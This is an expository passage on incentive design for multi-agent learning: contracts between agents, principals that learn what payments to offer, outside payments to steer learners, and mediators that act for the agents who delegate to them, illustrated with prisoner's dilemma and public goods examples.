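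Under the contract mechanism, each player can name a partner, an action for the partner and an action that it will take itself at every step. If two players submit matching offers, the simulator blocks every other action, so both must do as agreed. Two agents with access to contracts consistently achieved a two-way tie against a third agent without access. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair and discarded less. Over 50 games, the players that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

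Gifting has a fixed prize, so the allies' gain comes entirely from the player they leave out. That player would block the alliance if the contract required every player's consent, but Hughes and colleagues' contracts need consent only from the two agents they bind.

Hughes and colleagues call forced actions a heavy-handed way to enforce a contract, and they also tried a method closer to contract law. Agents that signed had six steps to do what they had promised, and lost 1 if they failed. Early in training the agents acted at random and broke most of their contracts, so they learned that it was safest never to sign, which is the same problem that MOCA addresses. The researchers therefore made the agents' hands "tremble" during training by having the program regularly pick a random contract for two free agents and make each of them offer it with a probability of at least 50%. The agents first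 learned to sign contracts to discard, which they would have done anyway, and later discovered contracts to exchange chips. They gave fewer chips than under forced actions, probably because some agents still broke their contracts and the others had reason to be wary.

Fines and forced actions cope with different kinds of change. In the running example, if all the rewards grow tenfold, a fine of 1.5 no longer deters defection, but a forced action still ensures cooperation. Now suppose the rewards stay the same, except that on one occasion cooperating unexpectedly lowers agent 1's reward by 3, while still raising agent 2's by only 2. The pair would then be better off if agent 1 defected, which a forced action would prevent. A fine of 2, paid to agent 2, would allow it. This fine equals the harm that defection does to agent 2, so agent 1 defects only when cooperating would lower its own reward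 by more than 2, and the fine fully compensates agent 2.

Forcing actions also requires someone to control what the agents do, and the agents must specify those actions in advance. Gifting has only three options on each turn, but Hughes and colleagues expect that agreeing on individual actions would be too laborious in a larger world, such as a grid that agents move around. They suggest instead using contracts about more abstract features of the situation, or a central agent to which the members of an alliance could delegate their choices.

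## A principal that learns what to pay

The contracts so far came from one of the players and moved reward between players. But often the party that wants a particular outcome isn't a player. A platform may want its sellers to behave well, or a company may hand a task to somebody else's software. Such a principal pays with its own money and may see only the results of the agents' actions.

### Paying for results

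Suppose an agent can make an effort, which costs it 1, or make none. The task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent makes the effort and 0.2 if it doesn't. A principal that could see the effort would simply pay 1 for it. One that sees only whether the task succeeded has to offer a bonus *b* for success. The agent then expects 0.8*b* − 1 with effort and 0.2*b* without, so it makes the effort only if

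0.8*b* − 1 ≥ 0.2*b*, which means *b* ≥ 5/3.

With the smallest sufficient bonus, the agent expects 0.8 × 5/3 = 4/3 for an effort that cost it 1. It keeps 1/3, the same amount it could expect from succeeding by luck without effort. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal could avoid paying the extra 1/3 by paying the agent 4/3 for success and charging it 1/3 for failure, but the standard models assume limited liability, which means that payments can't be negative.

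The extra 1/3 can prevent useful work. If success is worth *V* to the principal, effort adds 0.6*V* in expectation and costs the agent 1, so it raises welfare whenever *V* is above 5/3. But inducing effort costs the principal 4/3, so the principal profits from the bonus only if *V* is above 20/9, or about 2.2. If *V* is 2, a profit-seeking principal offers nothing. A principal that cared about total welfare would offer the bonus, since the payment is a transfer and doesn't reduce that total.

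The bonus also has to be the right size. If *V* is 5, a bonus of 5/3 earns the principal about 2.67 on average, but a slightly smaller one earns it only about 0.67 because the agent stops making the effort. The best bonus is the smallest one that still motivates the agent, and the principal may not know how large that is. That amount can depend on what the agent believes. An agent that thinks effort raises the chance of success only to 0.6 needs a bonus of 2.5, even if the true figure is 0.8. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies this problem in tasks with many steps.

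A principal that doesn't know the agent's costs can try different contracts and observe the outcomes. Its regret is the profit it loses compared with always offering the best single contract. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that with *m* possible outcomes and *T* rounds, the worst-case regret grows roughly as *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)). A contract that distinguishes more outcomes can be better targeted, but at this rate, halving the average loss per round takes about 8 times as many rounds with two outcomes and 64 times as many with five.

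Simpler contracts avoid this growth. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces, so the principal has only one number to learn. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3) for any number of outcomes. This regret is measured only against the best linear contract, and a more complicated contract might earn more. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) covers cases like the example above, where the agent has two actions and a private cost of effort. If that cost never changes, regret grows only as the square root of *T*.

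These methods have had some success with trained agents. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an agent chose which of two Llama language models would work on mathematics problems. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical best. That agent had already finished training. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) considers an agent that is still learning its own rewards, which the principal never sees. The agent's exploration adds to the principal's losses, but the principal's average loss still shrinks towards zero if the agent's mistakes become rare enough.

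### A contract for every state

Many tasks take more than one step. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place a hidden-action problem in every state of a longer task. Each step goes as follows:

1. The principal observes the state and offers a contract that lists a payment for each possible outcome.
2. The agent observes the state and the contract and chooses an action, which the principal can't see.
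3. The action leads to an outcome at random. The principal pays the amount listed, and the outcome influences the next state.

The principal and the agent each maximise their own total payoff over the whole task. In one example with two steps, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and each success is worth 14/9 to the principal. To motivate effort, the bonus for success must be at least 1, because effort raises the agent's chance of earning it by 0.8. With a bonus of 1, the principal expects 0.5 per step and the agent 0.1, for totals of 1 and 0.2.

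The principal could earn more by threatening to offer nothing in the second step if the first one fails. Success in the first step would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, so a first bonus of 0.9 would be enough. The principal's total would rise to 1.04, but the agent's would fall to 0.1. Their combined total would drop from 1.2 to 1.14 because the first step fails one time in ten despite the agent's effort, and the principal would then have to turn down a profitable deal. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They add that threats are especially unsuitable for learning agents, whose mistakes would trigger the punishment.

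Their method finds the equilibrium by alternating between training the agent and training the principal. The agent first learns its best response to every contract it could see, assuming the principal's later contracts stay fixed. The principal then learns its best contracts against those responses, and the cycle repeats. Nothing follows the last step of the task, so the first cycle finds the equilibrium for that step. Each later cycle extends the solution back by one step, so a task of *T* steps needs at most *T* + 1 cycles.

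This guarantee holds only if the task has a fixed length, each side's problem is solved exactly in every cycle, and an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. If the task has no end, the alternation may never settle.

In the practical version, both sides use deep Q-networks. The principal learns which action to aim for in each state, and a linear program finds the smallest payments that make the agent choose it. The program uses the agent's value estimates, so the principal needs access to the agent during training. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues test the finished contracts on an agent whose estimates the principal can't see. In randomly generated tasks with 1,023 states, the principal earned within about 2% of the optimum, although it aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. Its errors were probably mostly in states that the agent rarely reached.

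The smallest payments that work leave the agent indifferent between actions, so a small error in them can change its behaviour. The researchers therefore propose "nudging", which means paying slightly more than the calculation requires.

### Paying two agents to cooperate

The same researchers also tried their method on a social dilemma, the Coin Game. A red and a blue agent move around a 7×7 grid for 50 steps. Each gets 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for taking one of the other's, which deprives the other agent of 1. Here the principal can see the agents' actions. Its main aim is to maximise welfare, and its secondary aim is to minimise payments. It recommends an action to each agent and pays those that comply. The payments are meant to make compliance the best choice whatever the other agent does, because independent learners can't be relied on to find a good equilibrium.

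During training, the principal found a plan that matched the welfare of fully cooperative agents, and paid out just over 30% of that welfare. The researchers then trained new, selfish agents from scratch under the finished payment rules. Those agents followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states, and welfare stayed close to the optimum.

For comparison, the researchers spent the same budget on paying each agent a fixed share of the other's reward. Welfare was much lower because this scheme overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. They adapted the scheme from the formal contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues but left out the hand-written conditions that made those contracts effective. The comparison therefore suggests that learned conditions work better than none, but it does not show that they work better than good hand-written ones.

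Results were worse on a 3×3 grid, even though the game is simpler. New agents found strategies that earned 5% to 10% more than following the advice, and welfare fell short of the optimum. The researchers suspect the cause was a training shortcut in which each agent followed either all of the advice in an episode or none of it. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare solved the problem. Testing on new agents was essential because the training results showed no sign of the problem.

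### Promises that cost nothing

The payments in the Coin Game came from outside, so somebody would have to fund them. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first presented in 2003) works out how much an outsider needs to spend. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents must believe the promises. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or collect money from anyone.

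Suppose two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what it would get there alone. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

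The minimum cost of inducing a single target outcome is the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by unilaterally deviating from it. This is zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium, as mutual hunting is in Stag Hunt. If a lone hunter gets −10 and a forager gets 1, an outsider can make hunting dominant by promising a lone hunter slightly more than 11. If both agents then hunt, the outsider pays nothing.

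Mutual cooperation in the running example is not an equilibrium. Each agent would gain 1 by defecting, so the outsider has to pay each of them 1, or 2 in total, every time they play. Cooperation raises the agents' combined reward from the game from −4 to −2, a gain equal to what the outsider spends. A contract between the two agents that fines defection achieves the same cooperation for nothing, but the outsider doesn't need the agents' consent or have to collect a fine from anyone.

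Even a promise that is expected to cost nothing needs a reliable payer, because a promise of 10 from someone who clearly couldn't pay it would not influence the choice of provider. The theory also assumes that agents never use a dominated strategy, but learners try bad actions all the time, and each time they do, the payer may owe money on a promise that should have cost nothing.

### Steering agents that are still learning

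Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, calculate what such mistakes cost. Their principal tries to steer no-regret learners to a particular equilibrium as they repeatedly play the same game. It pays each agent a little for playing its part in that equilibrium and compensates it when the others don't play theirs. These payments make each agent's target action strictly dominant, so learners with vanishing regret have to adopt it.

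If play goes on long enough, any fixed total budget will be too small. No-regret learners can keep making mistakes indefinitely, as long as the mistakes become rarer, and the principal must pay the compensation those mistakes trigger. But the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In a game where each agent moves once, both the average payment and the distance from the target fall as *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. With 16 times as many rounds, the average payment halves and the total grows eightfold.

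Games with several moves are harder to steer if the principal sees only the moves that the agents make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. In general, no fixed limit on payments per round is high enough in this case. Steering works if the limit grows over time, but halving the average payment then takes 256 times as many rounds.

Payments can fade only because the target is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating alone even without them. In the running example, mutual cooperation would collapse as soon as payments fell below 1 per agent, however long the agents had been cooperating. Vanishing payments can therefore solve coordination problems like Stag Hunt, but not a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

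### Discovering what the agents want

To choose the right payments, the principal has to know the agents' payoffs. If an agent is a no-regret learner, the principal can't discover its payoffs by raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it. The agent reacts to its whole history, including earlier payments, so it might switch long after the payment became large enough.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the principal divide a fixed total payment among the agent's actions. After each round, the principal lowers the payment for the action the agent played and raises the others. In effect, it plays a zero-sum game in which it tries to minimize the agent's total reward. The average payments converge to the point where every action, with its payment included, is worth the same to the agent, so actions the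 agent likes less carry higher payments.

In the running example, suppose agent 2 always cooperates. Agent 1 gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. If the payments must add up to 2, they average 0.5 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, which makes both actions worth 0.5. The average payments differ by 1, which equals agent 1's temptation to defect.

With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It privately tells the others what to play and pays them well for obeying. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of joint actions, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and no method can learn such a game in fewer rounds than roughly the number of joint actions multiplied by the number of agents.

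A principal can learn from an agent's behaviour how much the agent prefers one of its own actions to another, but not how much the agent gains or loses from what others do. In the running example, the principal can learn that each agent gains 1 by defecting, but not that each defection lowers the other agent's payoff by 2. It would observe the same behaviour in a game where cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and helped nobody. So a principal that wants to raise welfare can't learn from behaviour alone whether cooperation is worth paying for.

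Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the principal a goal of its own. The principal learns the game, then steers the agents towards whatever maximises its own utility minus its payments. The payments may continue indefinitely if the result is worth more to the principal than they cost. Over time, the principal's average profit approaches the best it could have achieved had it known the game from the start.

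### Designing contracts for many games at once

The methods above solve each game separately. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains one neural network to write contracts for a range of games. The network takes as input the agents' costs, the chance of each outcome under every combination of actions, and the value of each outcome to the principal. It returns a payment to each agent for each outcome. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how agents would play under those contracts. The training program can calculate how a small change in a payment would affect the predicted play and, through it, the principal's profit.

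The predictions are correlated equilibria, where a common signal gives each agent a recommended action and none gains by disobeying. In the coarse version, agents must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. Thoma and colleagues tested the contracts on random two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player, where outcomes were worth between −5 and 5 to the principal. They evaluated each contract twice, once with the predicted equilibrium and once with one that a conventional solver calculated.

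| | Average gain, predicted play | Average gain, calculated play | Contracts that did not harm the principal, predicted | The same, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.05 | 79% | 52% |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.20 | 83% | 75% |

Most of the gain in the first row disappears under the more accurate calculation, and almost half of those contracts would have left the principal worse off than offering nothing. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the network learned to exploit errors in the predictor. When they used its contracts as starting points for a local search, the gains under calculated play rose to 0.29 and 0.52. For now, the network seems more useful for suggesting contracts than for making the final choice.

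### When the principal's interest differs from welfare

The principal in the Coin Game pursued welfare because its designers gave it that objective. Thoma and colleagues' network maximises the principal's profit, and they leave hard constraints on welfare or fairness to future work. Formal contracts could work with a self-interested proposer because the proposer could collect the gains and the others could refuse a bad offer. An outside principal that can only pay out cannot collect the gains, and no agent can refuse the principal's influence on the others.

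An outsider can use this influence to undo a contract. Suppose the agents in the running example have agreed on a fine of 1.5 for defecting, so that both cooperate and get −1. An outsider that profits from their defection offers each of them slightly more than 0.5 to defect. This makes defection dominant again. Both agents willingly take the bribe, but each ends up with about −1.5 including the bribe, which is worse than the −1 they got by cooperating. A higher fine gives some protection, because the outsider must offer each agent more than *f* − 1 when the fine is *f*.

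A principal inside the game can also do harm. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a Sender that sees a whole grid but can't move, and a Receiver that collects objects but sees only nearby cells. At the start of each episode, the Sender can offer advice in return for a share of the Receiver's reward. The Sender also commits to how often the advice will serve the Receiver's interests rather than the Sender's. If the Receiver refuses, it gets no advice in that episode.

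In the clearest case, the two agents wanted exactly the same objects. When advice was free and the Receiver could see only adjacent cells, each agent's reward was about 53.7 per episode. Once the Sender could charge, its reward rose to 78.5 and the Receiver's fell to 6.3. Their combined reward dropped from 107.4 to 84.8, probably because the Receiver refused some offers and then had to search alone. The agents had no dilemma to solve, and the option to charge created a conflict between them. The combined reward was lower with contracts in all twelve combinations of shared interest and visibility that Sreenivas and Larson tested, although some differences were very small.

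The Receiver still did better than it did alone, when it scored −20.8. When it could see five cells in every direction, it scored 11.7 alone and kept 20.1 under the contracts. The Sender typically demanded at least 80% of the Receiver's reward when the Receiver could see little, but about 60% when it could see more.

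## Mediators that act for the agents who consent

Unlike a formal contract, which changes the agents' rewards but lets them choose their own actions, a mediator leaves the rewards unchanged and chooses actions for the agents that consent. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) set out the standard theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium*.

Before play, the mediator announces a plan for every coalition, meaning every set of agents that might delegate to it. Each plan gives an action for each member and may involve chance. Each agent then either delegates or plays for itself, without knowing what the others have decided. The mediator acts only for the agents that delegated. If it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

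The general definition also lets agents send messages to the mediator. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a "minimal" mediator, which learns only who has delegated, can produce every mediated equilibrium without them. An agent can't delegate and then do something else, so it can deviate only by not delegating.

### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that in the running example each agent has a third action, delegating to a mediator. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

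| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1 delegates | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If agent 2 cooperates or defects, agent 1 gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting, and 1 more than from cooperating. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets −1 by delegating, −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, which means that it is never worse than either of the other actions and sometimes better.

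Delegating only weakly dominates defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. An agent that is sure the other will defect gains nothing by delegating. If agent 2 delegates with probability *q*, agent 1 earns *q* more by delegating than by defecting. Learners that occasionally try delegation will therefore move towards it, but slowly at first. A contract with a fine of 1.5 gives them a stronger incentive to cooperate, because it makes cooperation strictly better than defection whatever the other agent does.

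An adviser that only recommends actions could not achieve this. Its recommendations would have to form a correlated equilibrium, but in the prisoner's dilemma an agent told to cooperate always gains by disobeying. Agents that accept a mediator's help can't disobey, and the mediator can act differently depending on who has accepted. The terminology varies, and *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) uses "mediator" for a party that recommends actions.

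A mediator also differs from a contract that transfers reward. As Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out in *Group Dominant Strategies*, the agents always end up playing some combination of actions from the original game and receiving its original payoffs, so nobody has to hold a deposit or collect a fine. Of the earlier devices, the most similar are the forced-action contracts of Hughes and colleagues, in which two agents name each other and the actions they will take. A mediator's plan also specifies what happens to the agents who sign if others don't.

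### Lotteries in place of payments

In the running example, both agents get the same payoff from mutual cooperation. In other games, the best outcome requires some agent to lose out, and a mediator has no money to compensate that agent. If the agents are interchangeable, the mediator can instead choose at random who loses out.

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, where each agent sends a job to one of two machines and wants as little delay as possible. With ten jobs, the first machine always delays each job by 1.01, while the second delays each job by 1 if all ten use it and causes no delay otherwise. The second machine is better for each agent whatever the others do, so all ten use it and the total delay is 10. If one job moved to the first machine, the total would be 1.01.

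The mediator picks that one job at random, so each agent that delegates expects a delay of about 0.1. If an agent refuses, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the second machine and the refusing agent faces a delay of at least 1, so every agent delegates. An adviser could run the same lottery, but the agent that lost it would ignore the advice.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with maximum welfare. A game is symmetric if the agents have the same actions and swapping two agents merely swaps their payoffs. The mediator's lottery gives each agent an equal share of the maximum welfare in expectation, so the mediator needs a threat that holds a lone refuser to that share or less. The other agents, acting together through the mediator, can hold the refuser to the most it can guarantee itself. That amount is never more than an equal share,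 because if one agent could guarantee itself more whatever the others did, then by symmetry all of them could do so at once, and their total would exceed the maximum.

### Groups that leave together

A Nash equilibrium protects the plan only against agents that deviate alone. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can change their strategies together in a way that benefits every member. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents gain by switching to cooperation together. Delegation to the mediator by both agents is a strong equilibrium. In the running example, an agent can get more than −1 only if the other gets −3, so no joint change benefits both.

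Strong equilibria rarely exist without a mediator. With one, they exist in every symmetric game that is balanced, which means that the agents can divide their joint earnings so that no group could do better on its own. The chip game of Hughes and colleagues is not balanced, because three players compete for a prize of 1 and any two of them can ensure that the third loses. If a mediator gave each player a third of the prize, any two players could leave together and average a half each.

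Sometimes the plan only needs protection against small groups. According to Tennenholtz, a symmetric game with *n* agents has a welfare-maximising mediated equilibrium that withstands every group of up to *k* agents if *k*! divides *n*. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a symmetric game among them would have an equilibrium that withstands groups of up to five. With three agents, the theorem does not guarantee protection even against pairs, because 2! does not divide 3.

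A mediator can do more if it has more information. In *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study mediators that differ in what they can observe. The best informed, like a network router that carries everyone's messages, see the actions of the agents that stayed out and choose the coalition's actions in response, but can't alter the outsiders' actions. Such a mediator can make the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent a strong equilibrium in any game where all agents have the same options and those that choose the same option get the same payoff. For example, the agents could be jobs of different sizes choosing among machines, as long as jobs on the same machine face the same delay.

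Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz also define a stricter standard, group dominance, under which no group can gain by deviating, whatever the agents outside the group do. Delegating meets this standard in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the mediator knows only who has delegated. They argue that the prisoner's dilemma is in a sense the only game where so little information is enough.

### Free-riding on a coalition

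A mediator for three or more agents has to decide what to do when only some of them delegate. This is difficult in the public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 2, where each agent invests either one unit or nothing.

| Number of investors | Each investor gets | Each other agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

A mediator that always does what is best for its coalition does not invest for a single member, who would lose 1/3, but it invests for two, who gain 1/3 each. If two agents have delegated, the third gets 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it stays out. Neither member gains by leaving, because the mediator would then stop investing for the other and both would get 0. The coalition therefore stays at two members, and welfare is 2 instead of 3.

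Ivanov and colleagues remove the temptation to stay out by having the mediator invest for a coalition of two only with probability *p*. The outsider's expected payoff is then 4*p*/3, which at *p* = 0.75 equals the 1 it would get by joining. At that probability, each coalition member's expected payoff falls from 1/3 to 1/4. This loss doesn't occur in equilibrium, because all three agents delegate and the mediator then always invests.

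A mediator could also refuse to invest for fewer than three agents, like a contract that needs every signature. That would deter free-riding more strongly, but two willing agents would get nothing whenever the third stayed out by mistake. Investing with probability 0.75 removes the third agent's gain from staying out and reduces the two willing agents' payoff as little as possible.

### Training a mediator

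The calculation above requires a known game and a plan for every coalition. With 25 agents there are over 33 million possible coalitions, and in a Markov game the best actions may be unknown. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train the mediator by reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents. (Researchers have also asked language models to write the plans, as the next section describes.)

Each agent is an ordinary selfish learner with one extra action, which is to delegate. The mediator is a neural network that takes as input what a member observes and who else is in the coalition, and returns an action for that member. Its basic objective is the total reward of the coalition's members. Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator with only this objective naive, because it ignores whether the agents will want to delegate. They add two constraints:

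- **Joining must pay.** An agent in the coalition must expect at least as much as it would get by leaving.
- **Staying out must not pay.** An agent outside the coalition must expect no more than it would get by joining.

Both constraints apply on average over the coalitions that might form, since an agent chooses before it knows what the others will do. A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what the agents would have done themselves, so the problem always has a solution.

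To check the constraints, the mediator has to compare what happened with what would have happened in a different coalition. A second network, the critic, estimates each agent's future reward for any coalition, whether or not the agent belongs to it. Training the critic requires all agents' observations and rewards, but the trained mediator needs only the coalition members' observations.

The constraints enter training through multipliers, which are weights that the program adjusts as it goes. When the mediator acts for agent *i*, it maximises

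(sum of members' rewards) + λᵢ × (agent *i*'s reward) − (sum over outsiders *j* of μⱼ × agent *j*'s reward).

If agent *i* would do better outside, λᵢ grows and the mediator gives more weight to that agent's interests. If outsider *j* does better than it would inside, μⱼ grows and the mediator gives more weight to lowering *j*'s reward. Each multiplier shrinks when its constraint holds by a margin.

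Ivanov and colleagues stress that the second adjustment makes a partial coalition cooperate less but does not punish outsiders. The distinction is slight, because the mediator accepts a loss for its members to make staying out less attractive, as with the drop from 1/3 to 0.25 above.

The mediator method assumes only that agents shift towards whatever brings them more reward, whereas LIO, the agent that learns what rewards to give others, had to know or estimate how its partner learns.

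In a prisoner's dilemma, even the naive mediator worked. Agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without it. When it was available, they delegated to it in about 96% of games, and it learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when acting for both agents and only about 1% of the time when acting for one. Free-riding on a coalition isn't possible with two agents, because the mediator has no incentive to cooperate on behalf of only one.

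The public goods game was harder. The table gives average rewards, scaled so that 1 is the most the agents could achieve together. Results are averaged over ten runs.

| Agents | Multiplier | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator's score is close to the two thirds that theory predicts when one agent free-rides. The constrained mediator learned to invest for two members with probability 0.774, near the ideal 0.75. Its agents delegated about 92% of the time. At these rates, an agent's expected score is roughly 0.87 whether or not it delegates, which may be why the agents didn't delegate every time.

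The naive mediator achieved almost nothing in the groups of ten and 25 agents. Investing benefits a coalition's members only if there are at least six of them, and with exactly six, each member would get 0.2 while each outsider got 1.2. A coalition of six could in theory be stable, because the mediator would stop investing if one member left. But agents delegated only 16% of the time in the group of ten and 12% in the group of 25, so the average coalition had about two members in the first and three in the second. The constrained mediator kept delegation above 90% in both groups.

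### How long an agent is bound

In a game with many steps, agents could delegate for one step at a time or for longer. Ivanov and colleagues call the length of each delegation the commitment window. With a window of *k*, agents choose once every *k* steps whether to delegate, and those that do can't withdraw until the window ends.

A longer window lets a gain in one step make up for a loss in another. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-step dilemma in which mutual defection always gives both agents 0. Mutual cooperation gives −1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 in the first step, then 2 to each in the second. With a window of 1, agent 1 delegated only about 1% of the time in the first step. With a window of 2, delegating gives agent 1 a total of −1 + 2 = 1, and it delegated 99% of the time. A contract could have solved the same problem by having agent 2 pay agent 1 in the first step.

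The effect is larger in the repeated public goods game. Three agents start with one unit each and play ten turns. In each turn, an agent may invest half of what it has, and the game doubles the total invested and divides it equally among the three. Because the gains compound, each agent ends up with about 57.7 units if everyone invests every turn.

| | Window of 1 | Window of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 |
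| Naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 |

The rules of the game explain why the window matters so much. Suppose all three agents have the same amount and two of them delegate to the naive mediator. In that turn, the third agent multiplies its holdings by about 1.67 if it stays out and by 1.5 if it joins. But if it stays out for all ten turns, it ends up with only 15.7 units, because the other two have much less to invest and finish with 4.7 each. The group then makes about 13% of the possible gain, which is close to the naive mediator's 0.145. With a window of 10, the agent ends up with 57.7 units if it joins and 15.7 if it stays out, so it joins even without the constraints.

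If the other two agents always delegated, an agent with perfect foresight would do best to join them in every turn except the last, even without the long window, because free-riding early shrinks the investments it benefits from later. The learners evidently didn't find this strategy, and the long window made it unnecessary. The constrained mediator helped with a window of 1 but recovered less than half of the possible gain. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that their multipliers, which stayed the same in every state, may have been too crude, or that mediators with such short windows may be less powerful. With ten agents, the naive mediator achieved nothing and the constrained one scored 0.729.

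Ivanov and colleagues chose these small games because they knew the best policy for each in advance. A program that maximised the group's reward would have found that policy easily. The experiments therefore test whether a mediator can learn to make agents delegate, but not whether it can do so while also working out a good plan for a complicated environment such as Harvest.

### When the agents are not equal

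The theorem on symmetric games doesn't cover agents with different roles. Ivanov and colleagues add an action to the prisoner's dilemma that lets agent 2 sacrifice its own payoff to benefit agent 1.

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

Welfare is highest, at 5, when agent 2 sacrifices. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice whenever both agents delegated, so agent 2 never delegated and each agent got 1. A mediator can keep agent 2 in the coalition by choosing the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half. Agent 2's expected payoff is then 1, the same as from mutual defection, and expected welfare is 4.5. The constrained mediator learned to choose the sacrifice in about 40% of games. Both agents almost always delegated, and welfare reached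 about 4.35.

With transfers, the agents could have had all 5, since agent 1 could have paid agent 2 slightly more than 1 for the sacrifice. Without transfers, they get half a unit less because agent 2 must be compensated with favourable outcomes instead of money.

Davis and colleagues calculate how large this loss can be when two jobs of different sizes share two machines and delay grows in proportion to the load. In the worst case, one job has size 1 and the other 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs on it, and the slow machine is 3.83 times slower. Total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest when the small job uses the slow machine, with a delay of 3.83, and the large job uses the fast one. But the agent that owns the small job can refuse this plan and use the fast machine, where its delay is at most 3.41 wherever the large job goes, so no threat can make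 it accept. The best mediated equilibrium has a weighted total delay about 21% above the minimum.

Sharing the fast machine delays the large job by one extra unit, while moving to the slow one would delay the small job by only about 0.4. A modest payment would therefore solve the problem if delay had a monetary value for both. Davis and colleagues prove that, for machines whose delays can rise in any pattern, a mediator's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of the best ordinary Nash equilibrium.

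### The Pareto mediator

The threats behind the existence theorem can hurt the agents that carry them out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a restaurant reservation platform that wants every customer to delegate to it. If one customer refuses, the platform sends all the others to that customer's restaurant to crowd it out. In equilibrium everyone delegates, so the threat is never carried out. But learning agents constantly try refusing, and when there are many of them, they rarely all delegate at once.

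McAleer and colleagues propose a gentler rule. Each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate to the mediator. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator calculates what each would get if everyone played the submitted actions. It then looks for actions that maximize the delegating agents' total reward without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. Agents that don't delegate play what they submitted.

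In the running example, suppose both agents delegate and submit defection. The submitted actions would give each agent −2, so the mediator switches both to cooperation and each gets −1. If agent 1 had submitted cooperation and agent 2 defection, the mediator couldn't have changed either action, because agent 2 would get 0 and every other outcome would give it less. An agent's submitted action is therefore its fallback, and in this example an agent does best to submit defection.

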